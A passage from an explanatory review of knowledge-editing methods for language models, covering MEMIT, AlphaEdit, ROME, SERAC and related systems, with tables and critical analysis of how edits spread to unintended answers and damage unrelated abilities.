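| Who founded Microsoft? | Steve Jobs | Steve Jobs | Steve Jobs |
| When was Microsoft founded? | 1975 | Steve Jobs | 1975 |
| Which university did Microsoft's founder attend? | Reed College | Steve Jobs | Harvard |

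Ye and colleagues call this problem non-identifiability. They measure how well a model $P_\theta$ fits the target text with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,P_\theta) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{P_\theta(x)},$$

where $p$ is the distribution of that text. If the request is a single sentence $x^*$, this is just $-\ln P_\theta(x^*)$, which depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of that sentence. A question that is not in the request has $p(x)=0$ and adds nothing to the sum, so the fit can be perfect whatever the model answers.

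The editor starts with a trained model and leaves most of its answers unchanged. This is right for questions outside the edit's scope, but wrong for answers that should change as a consequence of the edit. A method that disturbs the model as little as possible will tend to leave the founder's university as Harvard, even when the edit implies a different one.

Something other than the edit request must therefore determine which edited model results. Ye and colleagues describe three approaches: adding examples of the edit's consequences, constraining the edit using research on how models work internally, and training a second network to propose weight changes. The third requires good edited models to learn from, which are hard to obtain. Most research has followed the second approach, which includes MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and Ye and colleagues find two problems with it.

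### A constraint with two meanings

Research on language models suggests that the internal signal at the subject's last token plays a large part in recalling facts, so MEMIT changes the output that certain layers produce for that signal. The edit is meant to make the model answer "Steve Jobs" when asked who founded Microsoft, but the same change also fits a model that answers "Steve Jobs" whenever Microsoft appears.

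Ye and colleagues tested which rule the models followed by making one edit at a time using EVOKE, a dataset of false facts. They counted how often the new answer was more probable than the correct one on questions for which that new answer was wrong. The table gives the percentages before and after editing.

| Model | Same subject, different relation | Different subject, same relation |
|---|---|---|
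| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 → 72.9 | 10.4 → 18.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.4 → 70.3 | 16.2 → 21.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.3 → 75.3 | 13.8 → 18.6 |

The edits succeeded at least 98.9% of the time. Such errors rose by five to eight percentage points on questions about different subjects, so Ye and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say there were virtually none. The effect on other questions about the same subject is far larger.

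A successful MEMIT edit can still change other behaviour partly because of how MEMIT calculates its keys. It puts random text in front of the subject and takes the key from the subject's last token, so the key does not depend on the relation. Because these models process text from left to right, the signal at "Microsoft" is identical in "Microsoft was founded by" and "Microsoft is based in". A null-space constraint at that matrix therefore cannot protect the key for one prompt without blocking the edit to the other. Later layers can still use the rest of the prompt to reach the right answer, but the edit request contains no examples that require them to.

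### Settings that outweigh the design

The second problem is that ordinary training settings can matter more than a carefully designed constraint. MEMIT searches for each fact's new internal signal in large steps, with a learning rate of 0.5, and shrinks the signal if it becomes too long. Most later methods of this kind, including AlphaEdit, kept both settings. Ye and colleagues found that the resulting signals were still much longer than the model's normal ones, but that they had normal lengths with a learning rate of 0.01.

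Ye and colleagues then compared this slower version with MEMIT-LTI, which adds three terms to the loss to stop edits from affecting other questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the slower version did better on every measure in the comparison. They attribute this to fixing one setting, but they also raised the step limit from 25 to 100, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. Either way, parameter settings that fit the requested facts about equally well led to different answers elsewhere, much as different seeds do in ordinary training.

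### Consequences that the model works out for itself

An edit may not need to store every consequence if the model can reason from the new fact. Ye and colleagues asked the edited models two-step questions in an ordinary chat format, and another language model scored the answers out of 100 for their use of the new fact. Qwen3.5 scored 6.4 before editing, 65.8 after editing with ROME, an earlier method that changes a single layer, and 60.8 after MEMIT. Most answers after ROME got either the top mark (56.7%) or the lowest (24.2%).

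These same kinds of edit made the new answer too probable on other questions about the subject. However, Ye and colleagues measured that error by comparing the probabilities of two answers, without the chat format. A model that reasons before it answers might avoid some of these mistakes, but they didn't test this.

### Directions that vary little

The edit requests discussed so far leave too much unspecified. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric reason why even a small weight change could do widespread damage. They argue that a layer's outputs vary greatly in some directions and hardly at all in others, and that the low-variation directions are fragile.

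They collect a layer's outputs for $n$ texts and subtract the average. They then find a set of perpendicular directions and a number $\sigma_k$ for each, called its singular value, which is large if the outputs vary a lot along it. The typical size of an output along direction $k$ is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. If an edit moves the output by $c_k$ along that direction, its relative change is

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}.$$

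In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 100,000 texts, the largest singular value is about 4,922 and the smallest about 0.0000385. The typical output is 15.6 along the direction of the largest and 0.00000012 along the direction of the smallest. A shift of 0.001 is about 0.006% of the typical output along the first direction, but more than 8,000 times that along the second.

The analysis assumes that the variation is very uneven, that a single edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and that the main directions stay roughly the same during a short series of edits. If every edit also pushes in the same direction, $R_k$ grows in proportion to the number of edits. Edits that push in different directions would partly cancel.

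$R_k$ can be large just because its denominator is tiny, whether or not later layers respond to the direction, so a large value does not mean that the model will fail. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and describe $R_k$ as a measure of fragility, not importance.

There are also reasons to doubt the measurements. After one MEMIT edit, $R_k$ in layer 30 averaged 201 over 4,096 directions, with a maximum of 820,000. That one direction contributes about 200 to the average (820,000 divided by 4,096), which is almost all of it. Its singular value is less than a hundred-millionth of the largest, which could be rounding error if the program used 32-bit numbers. Single edits with AlphaEdit, MEMIT and ROME appeared to shift the outputs of layers 10 to 30 by the same average amounts, to two decimal places. That would be surprising if the measured shifts came mainly from the edits.

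The evidence on stability is also irregular. Ren and colleagues scored how well the 2,000 strongest directions in layer 30 matched the original ones after editing, where 1 is perfect alignment. The score was 0.003 after one AlphaEdit edit, 0.940 after two and 0.002 after four. If damage were simply accumulating, the score would not normally recover after the second edit.

Over longer series of edits, a higher $R_k$ was associated with worse performance for MEMIT and ROME. For MEMIT, the rank correlation was −0.96 with accuracy on the edited facts and −0.73 with accuracy on unrelated ones. For AlphaEdit, the same correlations were −0.20 and 0.03. Since $R_k$ and the loss of accuracy both tend to grow as edits accumulate, even a strong correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

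### Directions of inputs, outputs and weights

This may seem to contradict the idea that rarely used directions are safe to edit. But the two claims concern different directions, as a simple edit to a weight matrix shows. If the editor adds $\Delta = ab^{\top}$ to the matrix, the output for an input $x$ changes by

$$\Delta x = a\,(b\cdot x).$$

The vector $b$ is an input direction that determines which inputs the edit affects, and $a$ is an output direction that determines how their outputs change. AlphaEdit restricts $b$ to directions that rarely appear in protected inputs. If $b\cdot x$ is exactly zero for a protected input $x$, the edit does not change its output, however fragile the direction $a$ is.

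$R_k$ concerns $a$. Suppose the restriction is only approximate and $b\cdot x$ is 0.001 for some protected input $x$. If $a$ has length 1, the edit changes the output for $x$ by 0.001 in the direction of $a$. That change is negligible if outputs in that direction are typically around 10, but it is ten times the usual size if they are typically around 0.0001. A small unintended change could therefore matter more in some output directions than in others, provided that later layers respond to those directions.

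CrispEdit restricts directions in the space of all the weights it edits, based on how much they change the model's predictions on sample text. It would exclude a change that reached a fragile output direction if the change noticeably altered those predictions, but could miss it if only other kinds of text were affected.

Edits to different layers can conflict because the outputs of one layer help form the inputs of the next. An editor may change how a later matrix responds to a direction because the original model rarely uses that direction. If an edit to an earlier layer starts sending signals in that direction, the later edit will affect inputs that it previously left alone. MEMIT recalculates the keys of the new facts at each layer, but its summary of the protected keys stays fixed. An estimate of slack from the original model can therefore become outdated during editing.

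### What the edited models lost

Ren and colleagues also tested edited models by changing facts one after another, letting each model write its own answers, and using another language model to judge them. After a full set of edits inserting false facts about popular Wikipedia subjects, Llama 3.1 8B scored zero on both the edited facts and unrelated questions with MEMIT and ROME. With AlphaEdit, it got 30.5% of the edited facts right, but its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 30.2% to 1.3%.

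The results for reasoning were less uniform. They came from mathematics tests on a version of Llama trained to reason step by step. With ROME, average accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points after ten edits and to nearly zero after 100. AlphaEdit caused little loss even after 100 edits. The paper's claim that editing weights consistently damages core abilities is therefore too broad, though AlphaEdit did cause severe losses on unrelated facts.

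Reasoning could also undo an edit. Some edited models began with the new fact but returned to the old one as they reasoned, or invented an explanation to connect the two. Even after single edits with ROME, the reasoning model answered only 18% of questions about consequences correctly. This result is much less encouraging than the scores Ye and colleagues report, but the questions and scoring were different.

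Even if the geometric explanation is wrong, overlapping keys and the leakage that BetaEdit tries to limit could produce many of these losses.

### Editing in an expert's judgement

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to edit a model to score business proposals as a particular expert would, which is a much less definite target than a fact. Nine experts had rated proposals on six qualities, such as technical validity and innovativeness. For each expert, the researchers used AlphaEdit to change Llama 3.1 8B with a few scored examples and a description of the expert's background. They then compared the edited model's scores for other proposals with the expert's own.

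| Difference from the expert's score | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 27.9% |
| One point | 27.8% | 30.6% |
| Two points or more | 54.3% | 41.6% |

The edit generalised to some extent, but more than 70% of the scores still differed from the expert's. AlphaEdit matched five of the nine experts better than prompting or fine-tuning did, but by no more than five percentage points. For one of the other four experts, fine-tuning was ahead by almost 26 points.

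Many scoring rules can fit a handful of examples, so the choice of examples mattered. The first edit raised average accuracy from 16.1% to 21.7%. Accuracy peaked at 25.4% after six edits and then fluctuated. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by up to 13 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts cannot fully put their criteria into words, or that they came up with their reasons only after making their judgements.

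Editing raised accuracy from 18.2% to 44.5% on technical validity, but only from 1.2% to 6.6% on innovativeness. These are the best results at any number of edits, so they may somewhat overstate the improvement. The edited model might also have learned little more than which scores an expert usually gives, since Lin and colleagues did not compare it with a model that always gives the expert's most common score.

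The expert scores used as the target were unstable. When the experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of their scores were unchanged. The reported shares are all multiples of one eighth, so this figure may come from as few as eight scores. The study did not measure whether the edits changed the model's behaviour on other tasks.

### More examples and tests of scope

Adding examples to an edit request directly reduces what it leaves open. The editor can include questions whose answers should change as a consequence of the edit, with their new answers, and unrelated questions with their old answers. Ye and colleagues object that collecting and training on so many examples defeats the purpose of a quick edit.

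Choosing examples to preserve can also do harm if their answers are taken unchecked from the unedited model. That model answers that Microsoft's founder attended Harvard, and protecting this answer would block a change that the edit should cause. The editor therefore needs to know the edit's scope before choosing what to protect. Protecting too much may also make the edit impossible, as in the model with two trees, where raising one prediction forced another down.

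Separate tests of scope take less work, because they only have to detect a problem. One EVOKE edit changes the musician Spike Hughes's city of origin from London to Philadelphia. The tests check whether the model still gives the correct profession for him and the correct origins for other people. They also check whether it now answers "cheesesteaks" when asked which famous food is associated with his city. Another test states the new fact just before an unrelated question, to see whether the model repeats that fact.

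Such tests could also help an editor choose between several versions of an edit, as with the jet classifier. The slower version of MEMIT would have scored better on them than the original, although the two were almost equally accurate on the requested facts. But no list of questions can cover everything outside the edit's scope.

### Storing edits outside the weights

An editor can also leave the model's weights alone and store the new facts separately. The system that Mitchell and colleagues introduced, called SERAC, works as follows:

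1. It saves each edit in a memory.
2. For each new question, a classifier estimates whether the question is in the scope of any saved edit.
3. If so, a second model answers using the most relevant edit. Otherwise, the original model answers as before.

Whenever the classifier correctly classifies a question as out of scope, the answer is the same as before the edit. In a test with ten edits and deliberately difficult questions, SERAC answered 91.3% of in-scope questions correctly and changed 2.8% of out-of-scope answers. No method that changed the weights answered more than 51% of in-scope questions correctly. The edited model had only 770 million parameters, and the other editing methods date from 2022 or earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence about current methods.

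Most of SERAC's errors came from its classifier, which decides whether a question falls within an edit's scope. The classifier recognised 98.5% of simple rephrasings but only 85.5% of harder cases, such as questions about an edit's consequences. In a fact-checking test, it correctly rejected only 70.6% of closely related claims outside the scope. The classifier learns from examples of questions inside and outside the scope, so it can be underspecified too. SERAC also uses only one saved edit per question, which could be a problem when an answer depends on two.

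Ren and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with two newer systems that store edits outside the weights. GRACE saves replacements for the model's internal signals and uses them when a new input produces a similar signal. SCR finds relevant facts in a collection of text and adds them to the prompt. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly after all the edits in the ZsRE question set.

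| Method | Edited questions | Rephrasings | Unrelated questions | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| GRACE | 60.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

GRACE applied its edits so narrowly that they had almost no effect on rephrased questions. SCR did best on every measure, probably because the model could read the new fact and reason from it. Even so, it missed more than half of the consequences.

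Storing edits this way slows every answer, because SCR has to search its collection and process a longer prompt for each question. A change to the weights adds no time once it is made. The memory also grows with every edit. Mitchell and colleagues suggest periodically training a copy of the model to imitate the whole system and then emptying the memory, but that would put the edits back into shared weights, where they could again affect other answers.
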